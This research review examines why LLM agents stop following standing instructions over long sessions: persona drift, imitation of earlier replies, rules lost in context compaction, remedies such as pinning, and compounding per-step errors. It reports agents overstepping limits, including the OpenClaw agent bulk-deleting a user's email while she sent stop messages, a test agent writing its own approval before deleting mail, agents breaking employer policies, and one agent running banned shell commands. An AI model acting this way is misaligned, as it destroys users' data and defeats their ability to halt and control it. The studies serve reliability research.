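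Both models that failed this test had shown no drift in the 30-step test, so their earlier stability may have come partly from repeating their past actions rather than from checking the goal at each step. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models had failed to detect the edit or had detected it but not followed it because it conflicted with the rest of the context.

Another possible explanation is that some models give the system prompt more authority than others do. The researchers tested this with a user message that directly contradicted the system prompt. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time, which fits their resistance to drift. But Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, even though it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models also didn't fit the pattern, since they usually followed the user but had adapted well in the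 goal reversal test.

### Rewriting the model's own replies

A more direct test of imitation is to change the model's earlier replies. *IHDec* (2026) reports that when the user's requests conflicted with the system prompt, compliance with the system prompt declined over successive turns. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with ones that GPT-4o had written to versions of the prompts without the conflicting requests. This reduced the decline, which is good evidence that a model's past failures to comply make further ones more likely.

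*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) separated the content of earlier replies from their length. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, in conversations where the user revealed the details of a task, such as a maths problem or a database query, one message at a time. The researchers then reran each conversation with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged."

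Replacing the model's replies with a placeholder raised the final score by an average of 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 2,973 conversations. In a subset of 264, the gain was 0.069, and it was 0.068 when the researchers repeated the placeholder until it was as long as the original reply. The small gain therefore came almost entirely from removing the content of the replies, not from shortening the history.

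Particular replies caused the harm. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, the researchers replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations, but most replacements changed nothing. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) describes a related test on Qwen3-8B. Hiding the passages where the model had committed to an answer helped specifically when the model was sticking to an earlier wrong answer. Both studies measured success at a task rather than compliance with a standing rule, so they are better evidence of imitation in general than of why models break rules.

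### Persona drift in long coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied the cautious manner that companies train into their assistants. A model asked for its favourite programming language may deny having preferences in a new chat but choose Python after hours of debugging. The researchers collected 57 long sessions, most of them programming work, from people who use coding agents. They copied the context at various points and asked such questions of a model that had read the copy, which left the original session undisturbed. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For comparison, the same model answered the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length.

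In the main comparison, which used one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real context than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 lost almost nothing. The researchers later added models that were current in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 lost 1.20 points, GPT-6 lost almost nothing, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between, so not all newer models resist this kind of drift.

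Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and declined slightly after that. Context from an unrelated session had a similar effect, as did a shuffled version of the real context. Slow forgetting would not produce this pattern. Almost any working material seems to change a model's manner early on, but filler of the same length does not.

The size of the effect is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge's scores fell by an average of 0.165 points across the sessions, but scores from five judges from different companies differed even in direction, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. All five judges' scores showed more drift in Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

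Ding and colleagues also ended the context with an explicit instruction to output one command and nothing else. Four Claude models broke this instruction more often after a real session than after filler. Distance cannot explain these failures, because the instruction came last. Newer models often followed strict formats almost perfectly.

Persona drift differs from breaking a user's rule, because nothing in these contexts told the models to deny having preferences. It still helps in judging the idea that models return to their trained habits as the context grows, because here the models moved away from a trained habit.

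### Levelling off and reminders

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. In one of their tasks, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. At each turn t, the researchers measured D_t, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions of the next token and those of GPT-4.1. This is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. They then fitted the equation

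D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b D_t

If b is between −2 and 0, D moves towards −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives 20.4.

The equation is weaker evidence of a stabilising force than it appears. If D scattered at random around a fixed average, with each value independent of the last, b would be about −1. The fitted values for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B were −0.96 and −1.05. The results suggest that D was not climbing, but the task lasted only eight turns, and in Canaverde and colleagues' test compliance fell over 50 turns. Divergence from GPT-4.1 is also an indirect measure of compliance, since a model can follow the same instruction and respond differently.

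Reminding the models of the original constraints lowered the level at which D was estimated to settle from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. The improvement for the 8B model is doubtful because its b was −2.44 with reminders. At that value, each departure from the estimated level leads to a larger one in the opposite direction, so D would never settle.

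The benefit was clearer in simulated customer service, where the models played customers with fixed goals. Dongre and colleagues found that two reminders of the goal reduced divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge's ratings of how well the models kept to their goals rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 on a five-point scale.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared different reminders in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open-weight models. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms.

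| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| Full description of the student, repeated | 35% to 38% |
| Two sentences referring back to the system prompt | 22% to 27% |
| Correction written for the specific behaviour that had drifted | 87% |

The two-sentence reminder added no information about the student, so it must have worked by making the model use the description already in its context. Sending reminders only when the ratings had slipped was no better than sending them on a fixed schedule. The specific corrections came from another model, which read the ratings and wrote advice for returning them to their starting level. Because the researchers used the same ratings to measure drift, part of the 87% results from the method itself. None of the reminders eliminated drift.

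A reminder can also work for reasons unrelated to the instruction it repeats. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens that told the model it was an AI assistant without preferences and demonstrated a strict output format. This restored the assistant's usual manner in nearly all the models. But on other formatting tasks, an exchange with the same structure that didn't mention the persona helped just as much, so interrupting the session may be enough.

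### Habits, wording and examples

Rules that go against a model's habits seem especially likely to fail. Chatbots often use bullet points in long summaries, and Gamage found that compliance declined most for the rule banning them. Leins and colleagues left out personas of students with few symptoms because earlier work had found almost no drift in such personas. These are presumably closer to the models' normal manner.

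However, few of these tests can isolate the effect of habit. Canaverde and colleagues chose rules that models break at least 70% of the time when nobody states them, so almost any failure in their test looks like a return to habit. The trading task is more informative because Arike and colleagues tested for drift in both directions. With a simple statement of the goal, agents told to maximise profit drifted towards cutting emissions, with scores of 0.51 to 0.93. Agents told to cut emissions drifted towards profit, with scores of 0.25 to 0.37. A trained preference might explain why one drift was larger, but not why both occurred.

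Clearer wording reduced drift in the same task. All four models drifted significantly less under pressure when the prompt added that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal". Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini fully recovered from inherited drift only after the prompt stated that the budget included the stocks the firm already held. Most other models improved little or not at all, so ambiguity explains some of the inherited drift but not most of it. Ambiguity also cannot explain why a model uses bullet points after the prompt plainly bans them.

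Dilution by length alone has the least support of the four explanations. Repeated tokens and neutral filler did much less harm than real content, and lengthening a placeholder reply made no difference. Relevant text may still compete with the instruction for attention, even if irrelevant text does not. To separate this effect from imitation, researchers need to keep the history equally long and relevant and change only whether the earlier replies obey the instruction. The test in *IHDec* comes close to this for system prompts that conflict with the user's requests, and its result favours imitation.

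Gamage proposes testing ordinary prohibitions by rerunning the late turns with a history in which every earlier response follows the rules. If Mistral's compliance with the bullet ban at turn 25 then rose from 20% to the 73% it showed at turn 5, imitation would explain the decline. If it stayed near 20%, competition for attention would be the more likely cause, perhaps together with the habit of using bullet points.

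## Tests and incidents in which the context is summarised

The agents in the last section broke rules whose exact wording was still in their context. After compaction, an agent often has only a model's summary of the text that contained the rule. The summary may omit the rule, or the agent may break the rule even when the summary includes it.

### How one agent compacts its history

Earendil's *Compaction Reference* documents each step for the coding agent Pi. Compaction starts when

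tokens in context > context window − 16,384

With a window of 128,000 tokens, the compaction threshold is 111,616 tokens. Pi checks it after each batch of tool calls, so compaction can happen in the middle of a task, without a new message from the user.

Pi then sends everything before roughly the last 20,000 tokens to the summariser. It normally makes this cut just before a user message. But if the agent has produced more than 20,000 tokens since the user last wrote, the cut falls after the user's message, so that message goes to the summariser too. This happens when an agent receives its goal and rules in one opening message and then works alone for hours.

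Next, Pi converts the older messages to plain text. It leaves out the model's reasoning and cuts each tool result to 2,000 characters, so a rule past that point in a file never reaches the summariser. Pi then sends the text in a separate request to a model, not necessarily the agent's own, which writes the summary. The summary has a heading for constraints and preferences.

From then on, the agent's model receives the system prompt, the tool definitions, the summary and the recent messages. The old messages stay in Pi's session file, but Pi no longer sends them to the model. At the next compaction, the summariser receives the previous summary and the messages that have become old since then. A rule omitted from the first summary returns only if someone repeats it or the agent comes across it again.

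### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Yue also told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to the post that Willison quotes. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote.

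The agent began deleting mail in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows three messages telling it to stop, sent between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, while the agent kept running commands. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes Yue's account of failing to stop the agent from a phone, then running to the computer, and reports that the post drew close to 10 million views.

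Compaction may not have been the whole cause. These accounts do not include the summary, so the explanation rests on Yue's own reading of events. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later reply in which Yue says she removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one and had not worked that part out. A lost instruction also cannot explain why the agent continued despite new messages telling it to stop. The messages may have waited in a queue while a command ran, or the model may have read them and carried on.

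### The experiment modelled on the incident

Wang and colleagues built their inbox test to resemble this incident. The mailbox held 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens, so the agent could not finish before compaction at 100,000 tokens. The agent could delete emails without approval. It deleted mail in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. When the next message restated the rule, it deleted mail in 13.

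The researchers made 20 runs up to the point of compaction and continued each with five different phrases, such as "Keep going," so the 100 sessions are not fully independent. The 25 sessions that kept the rule correspond to five of the 20 summaries, and the true survival rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 50%. No session went past 100,000 tokens with its history intact, so the test does not show how many deletions would have happened without compaction.

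In one session, the summary dropped the rule and changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. The agent then deleted ten emails. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is a new text, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. Some deletions still happened when the rule was restated, perhaps because the summary still described deletion as the agent's job. In one of the 13 remaining failures, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

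### How often summaries keep a rule

Wang and colleagues then built a larger test, ConPACT. They wrote 15 side constraints, which are standing rules that can be removed without changing the task's goal. Examples include drafting emails but never sending them, searching the web before every answer, and using metric units. They added each rule to the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings, compacted the histories, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the rule was still there. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with all of them.

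| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Last five turns only | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
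| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(The histories were about 220,000 tokens long for GPT-5.4-mini, which also had fewer trials, and 100,000 for the other methods.)

The average across the table is 17%, but GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50% and the other methods 6%. The prompt also made a large difference. The Anthropic prompt, from the company's public documentation, covers the state of the task, next steps and lessons learned, but doesn't mention constraints. Pi's prompt has a heading for constraints, which helped in tool use and research but not in chat.

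The test histories may make retention look worse than it is in practice. Each history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might treat a rule from the first one as lapsed, even though every rule began "For the rest of this session". The researchers also added the rules to finished histories, so the assistant's replies had been written without them. A summariser that reads 100,000 tokens of replies that don't follow a rule has some reason to treat it as unimportant.

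Wang and colleagues also tested what an agent does after compaction, using six rules that a model clearly follows or breaks in its replies and tool calls. The percentages exclude responses that the judge model could not classify. These were about a quarter of the responses in the first row, 14% to 15% in the next two rows and 1% in the last.

| What gpt-oss-120b had in its context | Compliance |
|---|---|
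| Full history, without the rule | 27.8% |
| Full history, with the rule | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary, followed by the rule | 99.7% |

Compaction removed nearly all of the rule's effect. But the model followed the rule more often with a short summary that ended with the rule than with the full history, so compaction can improve compliance if the software preserves the rule.

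### Length, place and wording

In the tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and fell as the history grew. The summaries stayed about the same length. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 533 tokens on average for a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 for one of 100,000, so a summary about 18% longer had to cover ten times as much material.

Rules near the end of the history survived more often. The table shows retention for gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt in the tool-use histories.

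| Where the user gave the rule | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle message | 70% | 57% |
| Last message | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the rule and the request for a summary, which comes at the end. Halving the history brings an early rule much closer to the request but hardly moves a late one. In normal use, Pi would usually keep the last message word for word, so the bottom row understates how well a recent rule survives. Users tend to give standing rules at the start, where they survive least well.

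Emphasising a rule helped a little. With the Anthropic prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9% of plainly worded rules, 22% of those introduced as "an important constraint", 19% of those that began "For the rest of this session", and 24% of those with both phrases. Repeating a rule in several messages also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions, with no further gain after about 30. Rules about how to reach an answer, such as searching the web first, were kept least often. Preferences such as metric units tended to be kept most often, but the best summariser in this comparison, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt, kept only 36% of them.

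### Rules from real work

Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues (requests to change software) and the histories of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, far more than in the main test, because some agents had restated the constraint as they worked.

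Losing these constraints seems to have affected behaviour much less. On multiple-choice questions, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant answer 80% to 86% of the time after compaction, and 93% to 98% of the time when the constraint came after the summary. Even the method that kept fewer than 1% of the constraints scored 80%. Perhaps many of the constraints matched what a programmer would do anyway, or the agents' earlier work already reflected them.

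Salle and colleagues found much higher retention in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept about 81% of the 269 constraints that users had given. But those constraints included descriptions of what to build, which a summary of the task is likely to repeat. Instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as those descriptions.

The choice of summarising model also mattered in the programming tests. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules against cheating at each compaction, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51, although the prompt explicitly asked for constraints to be included in the summary.

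### Company rules and trained norms

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents followed rules of the kind an employer might set. In each session, the agent read a policy, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did some ordinary work, and then received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the policy. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. Seven models each attempted nine tasks three times.

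No model broke the policy when it was in context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they never received it, so the compacted policy had lost nearly two-thirds of its effect. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, with Gemini 3.5 Flash at 4%. Chen suggests that a compacted policy can be worse than none, because DeepSeek broke the policy in only 37% of runs when it never received it. But DeepSeek broke it in 16 of 27 runs after compaction and 10 of 27 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

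The agent never broke the policy when a judge model found that it was still in the summary, but broke it 38% of the time when it was missing. These figures include summaries from attack tests. When three judge models rechecked 81 runs, the rates were 0% and 40%. Chen then edited the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the policy in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. The rate was also 0% with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. This is strong evidence that the missing text caused the violations.

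These histories were far shorter than the one in the inbox test, which may be why models always followed the rules that survived here. Chen also asked for very short summaries, so the headline figure of 30% applies to aggressive compaction. As the word limit dropped from 300 to 15, the share of policies that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

Chen had each of three models continue from summaries written by all three, to separate the summariser's influence from the agent's. Each cell shows the share of 15 runs that broke a company rule.

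| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM did well in the main test mostly because of its own summaries. When another model wrote the summaries, GLM broke the rules in about half of the runs. The rate of rule-breaking ranged from 9% to 60% across summarisers, averaged over agents, and from 29% to 55% across agents, averaged over summarisers. The agent clearly had some influence, although Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failures and the agent does not.

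Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for five company rules, including a spending limit and a requirement to write in English. The rate rose by only 6 points for four general safety norms that models often follow without instructions, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Training has stored those norms in the weights, where compaction cannot remove them. A safety test that covers only such norms would therefore miss most of the problem.

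The same loss occurs in widely used agent software. DeepSeek, acting as the agent, broke company rules in 65% of 20 runs with a summarising step in LangGraph and 95% with LangMem's summariser. It broke them in every run with a component of AutoGen that keeps only recent messages. In Chen's own software, there were no violations with a method that always kept the oldest turn, but the policy happened to be in that turn.

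### Repeated compaction

A long task may go through many compactions. If a rule has a 90% chance of surviving each one, and the chances are independent, its chance of surviving ten is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

The true share of rules that survive ten compactions could be higher, because some rules may be more likely to survive than others. If half of all rules always survive and the other half have an 80% chance of surviving each compaction, the average survival rate at the first compaction is still 90%, but 55% of the rules survive all ten.

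The results of Salle and colleagues' programming tests fit a falling rate of loss better than a constant one. The first compaction removed a third of the rules. If each later one had removed a third of those remaining, almost none of the original three would have been left after ten compactions, but on average about one was. Differences between summarising models could explain this. A rule may also be safer once it is in a summary, because it then appears under a heading instead of somewhere in a long conversation. If a rule had a 90% chance of surviving the first compaction and a 99% chance of surviving each later one, it would have an 82% chance of surviving all ten.

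Whether one rule survives a summary can also depend on whether others do. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes two very long runs, with 108 and 138 summaries, in which the agent needed a block of ten facts. Every summary contained either all ten or none. If ten rules behaved this way, each with a 90% chance of surviving one compaction, the chance that all ten survived it would be 90%, compared with 35% if they were independent. In one run, the block returned after it had disappeared, because a search by the agent happened to retrieve it. It then appeared in the next two summaries before disappearing again.

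Repeated compaction could be worse than the simple calculation suggests. According to *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), errors should grow faster than the number of compactions, because a mistake in one summary affects what goes into the next. A system that keeps the original text can avoid this by looking up what a summary left out. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

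An agent must notice that something is missing before it can look it up, and missing facts are easier to notice than missing rules. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which Claude compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary about 37 times shorter. Claude then answered eight of 20 questions correctly and reported that the information was gone for the other 12. The questions exposed the missing facts, but an agent can delete an email without ever discovering that a rule is missing. Pi tells the model that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. *Wait...what was I doing?* notes that software can also state which content it removed, which gives the agent a reason to look for it.

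### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to ask the summariser to keep every rule that should still apply. When Wang and colleagues added this request to the Anthropic prompt, retention in the chat histories rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B. The change requires almost no extra work, but the summaries still left out most of the rules.

Software can also protect rules by not summarising them. Many agent programs never compact the system message, and when Chen put company policies there, compaction did not increase violations. It increased them by 50 percentage points when the same policies were in a user's message, 45 when they were in a memory entry and 33 when they were in a tool's output. However, only someone who controls the system message can protect rules this way, and a user who gives a rule during a task often does not control it.

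Chen's alternative is pinning, in which the software stores the exact text of a rule and puts it back after every compaction. This reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It worked equally well when Chen pinned 15 irrelevant rules alongside the relevant one. Agents with the pinned policy completed 99% of the permitted actions, compared with 90% when the policy was in its original place, so pinning did not make them refuse too much.

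Pinning requires a rule that someone can quote, so it cannot protect unstated expectations. Rules also change, and a model cannot reliably tell a real change from text that imitates one. Chen concludes that changes to pinned rules need a trusted channel outside the conversation.

Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any standing rule into a separate list, which the software added after the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules, and compliance on multiple-choice questions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Processing a 100,000-token history took between 0.03 and 13 seconds, depending on how many user messages it contained.

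The extractor did worst on rules about actions, such as not sending emails, and missed 17% of these in the chat histories. The test was also easy, because every rule explicitly applied to the rest of the session. The extractor is prompted to ignore instructions that concern only the current task and to discard doubtful cases. Yue's instruction to hold off on acting applied to one clean-up job, so an extractor like this might have left it out. It would also miss a policy in a file, because it reads only the user's messages.

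Agent developers give users some control over what survives summarisation. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* lists what a Claude Code summary keeps, including the user's requests and intent, files, errors, pending tasks and current work, but it does not list standing rules as a separate item. Users who start summarisation themselves can tell Claude Code what to focus on, and Anthropic advises them to put rules that must last in the project's main instruction file. Claude Code also reloads skills, which are reusable sets of instructions, but it keeps only the beginning of long ones, so the most important instructions should come first.

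According to its documentation, OpenClaw automatically checks each summary's structure, unanswered requests and exact identifiers. The documentation does not list standing rules among these checks. If the summary still fails after a limited number of corrections, OpenClaw uses the best version and warns the user that older details or pending requests may be missing. OpenClaw can also reload sections of the user's instruction file after compaction, but only if the user turns this on.

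None of these remedies forces an agent to follow a rule, even when the rule is back in its context. In one run in *Delivery, Not Storage*, the prompt for every phase of the task repeated a ban on shell commands. After 15 summaries, the agent began using them anyway. It eventually ran 260, including 38 to search its saved session files for facts the summaries had dropped.

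## Studies of model size, task length and agent reliability

An agent can fail a long task without forgetting any of its instructions, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Larger models make fewer mistakes per step, so they can seem to retain instructions better than they do. Studies that score each step separately help distinguish these mistakes from forgotten instructions.

### Long tasks made of easy steps

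*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of many common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, without reasoning before answering.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time, yet the larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

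If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693. The difference in accuracy would be hard to detect in a test of single steps. These figures assume that accuracy stays constant, but Qwen3-32B's started close to 100% and must have averaged less than 95.5% over its first 15 turns.

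It is unclear why size helps. Sinha and colleagues considered whether larger models contain redundant circuits that average out errors. They imitated this redundancy by taking a majority vote among many answers from a smaller model, which helped only slightly.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy could fall during the task because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, larger models did better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so size largely removed the effect of length. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell even in these models, and it fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call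 self-conditioning.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, which may have reduced the influence of past turns.

Other remedies had drawbacks. Prompting models to check their earlier answers helped Gemma at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped, because this task requires only the latest total. In an agent, the same method would remove any rule the user gave at the start.

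Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters but did not reason first, could add no more than six. Qwen3-Next, a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention, beat larger models that use attention alone, although the models also differ in training.

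### Later tests

Errors in the context still make newer models perform worse. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by inserting wrong answers into their conversations. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38% of their performance on spatial reasoning problems and 40% on programming problems. Gemini could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, so reasoning may not protect every model from these errors. Reinforcement learning on conversations with deliberate errors improved small models' results by 43% to 60% compared with the same training without the errors.

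In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3 models keep a ledger for 400 steps without reasoning. At each step, the model copied a code, added two numbers, raised a counter by one and flagged any code that had appeared before. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. It made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. Part of the rise came from the design, since a code could reappear after 150 or 300 steps only late in a run. Later in the run, the model also mistook new codes for old ones more often, but it did not miss more repeats from 5 or 40 steps back.

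Larger models recognised repeats better. After step 173, the rate of first errors was 1.3% per step with 8 billion parameters, 0.16% with 14 billion and 0.05% with 32 billion. Size helped the counter less consistently, as it failed in 2 of 20 runs of the largest model but in none of the runs of the two middle-sized ones.

Serval then added 10 to one of the 8-billion-parameter model's past counter values. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. A reminder of the true value before each later message corrected all 20 runs within two steps.

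In a harder test, irrelevant text came before every message. The counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with no reminder, in none with an exact reminder before each message, and in 19 with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error produced a lasting correction in only 4 of 15 runs. The reminders came from software that knew the right answer, and an agent's developer may not have such software. Repeating the task's full rules before each step did not help. All eight runs with the rules repeated had an error involving repeated codes within 25 steps, while no run without them had one that early.

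In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, the model from the inbox experiment, on a calculation that required 196 tool calls. Each call depended on numbers the model had to carry over from earlier ones. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct. If every call had to succeed and errors were independent, this would imply 99.75% accuracy per call. However, another 71 runs, including some the researchers stopped during development, never produced an answer.

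Success collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, and also when it moved the same words from the reasoning channel into ordinary messages. But removing old reasoning may have helped Qwen3 in Sinha and colleagues' test, so no single policy suits every model and task.

### Correcting the history

If past errors cause new ones, deleting them from an agent's history may help. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies small models that repeat a tool call just after it has failed, points out that clearing the context also discards the diagnosis of the failure. Editing the history also does not undo any effects the errors had outside the context.

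Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents at 319 points in planning tasks, each after the agent had saved a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from those points.

| Change to the history | Remaining values the model got right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Uninformative note added | 51% |
| Truthful note giving the error and the correct value | 66% |
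| Error replaced by a false record that the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The false record contained the correct value, so it should have helped if the models were simply copying values they could read. It may not have helped because it made the work look finished.

In a second experiment, the history showed a failed database change as successful. The models completed 28% of these tasks, compared with 45% when the history correctly showed a failure. A compaction summary that lists an unfinished step as done could cause the same problem.

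### METR's time horizons

Errors per step are hard to count in realistic work, where there are many ways to reach a goal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead compares agents' success rates with the time human experts need for the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which fits a logistic curve to each agent's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

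The horizon was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and about 110 minutes for o3 in a later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January already contained few tasks that the latest models could not do.

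A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated 1,000 times, even if the agent had to follow a rule given at the start through all of them. An agent with a long time horizon could therefore still lose standing rules in a long session.

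### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

A user who wants an agent to keep to a spending limit needs much better odds than 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate them. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

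S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

The horizon for any other success rate p follows:

T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

For p = 0.99, the multiplier is 0.0145, so a 50% horizon of 10 hours implies a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was 0.25 (15 minutes versus 59 minutes), which Ord considered within the margin of error. The hazard would be constant if a task were a chain of subtasks that all had to succeed, and agents rarely recovered from mistakes.

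In February 2026, Ord changed position. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts newer fits of METR's data to a more general curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, and changed little as models improved. For humans, k was about 0.37. The table compares these values for a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

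| Value of k | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on a 40-hour task | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 6% | 9 minutes |
| 0.6 (typical model) | 84% | 20% | 31 seconds |
| 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 31% | 0.4 seconds |

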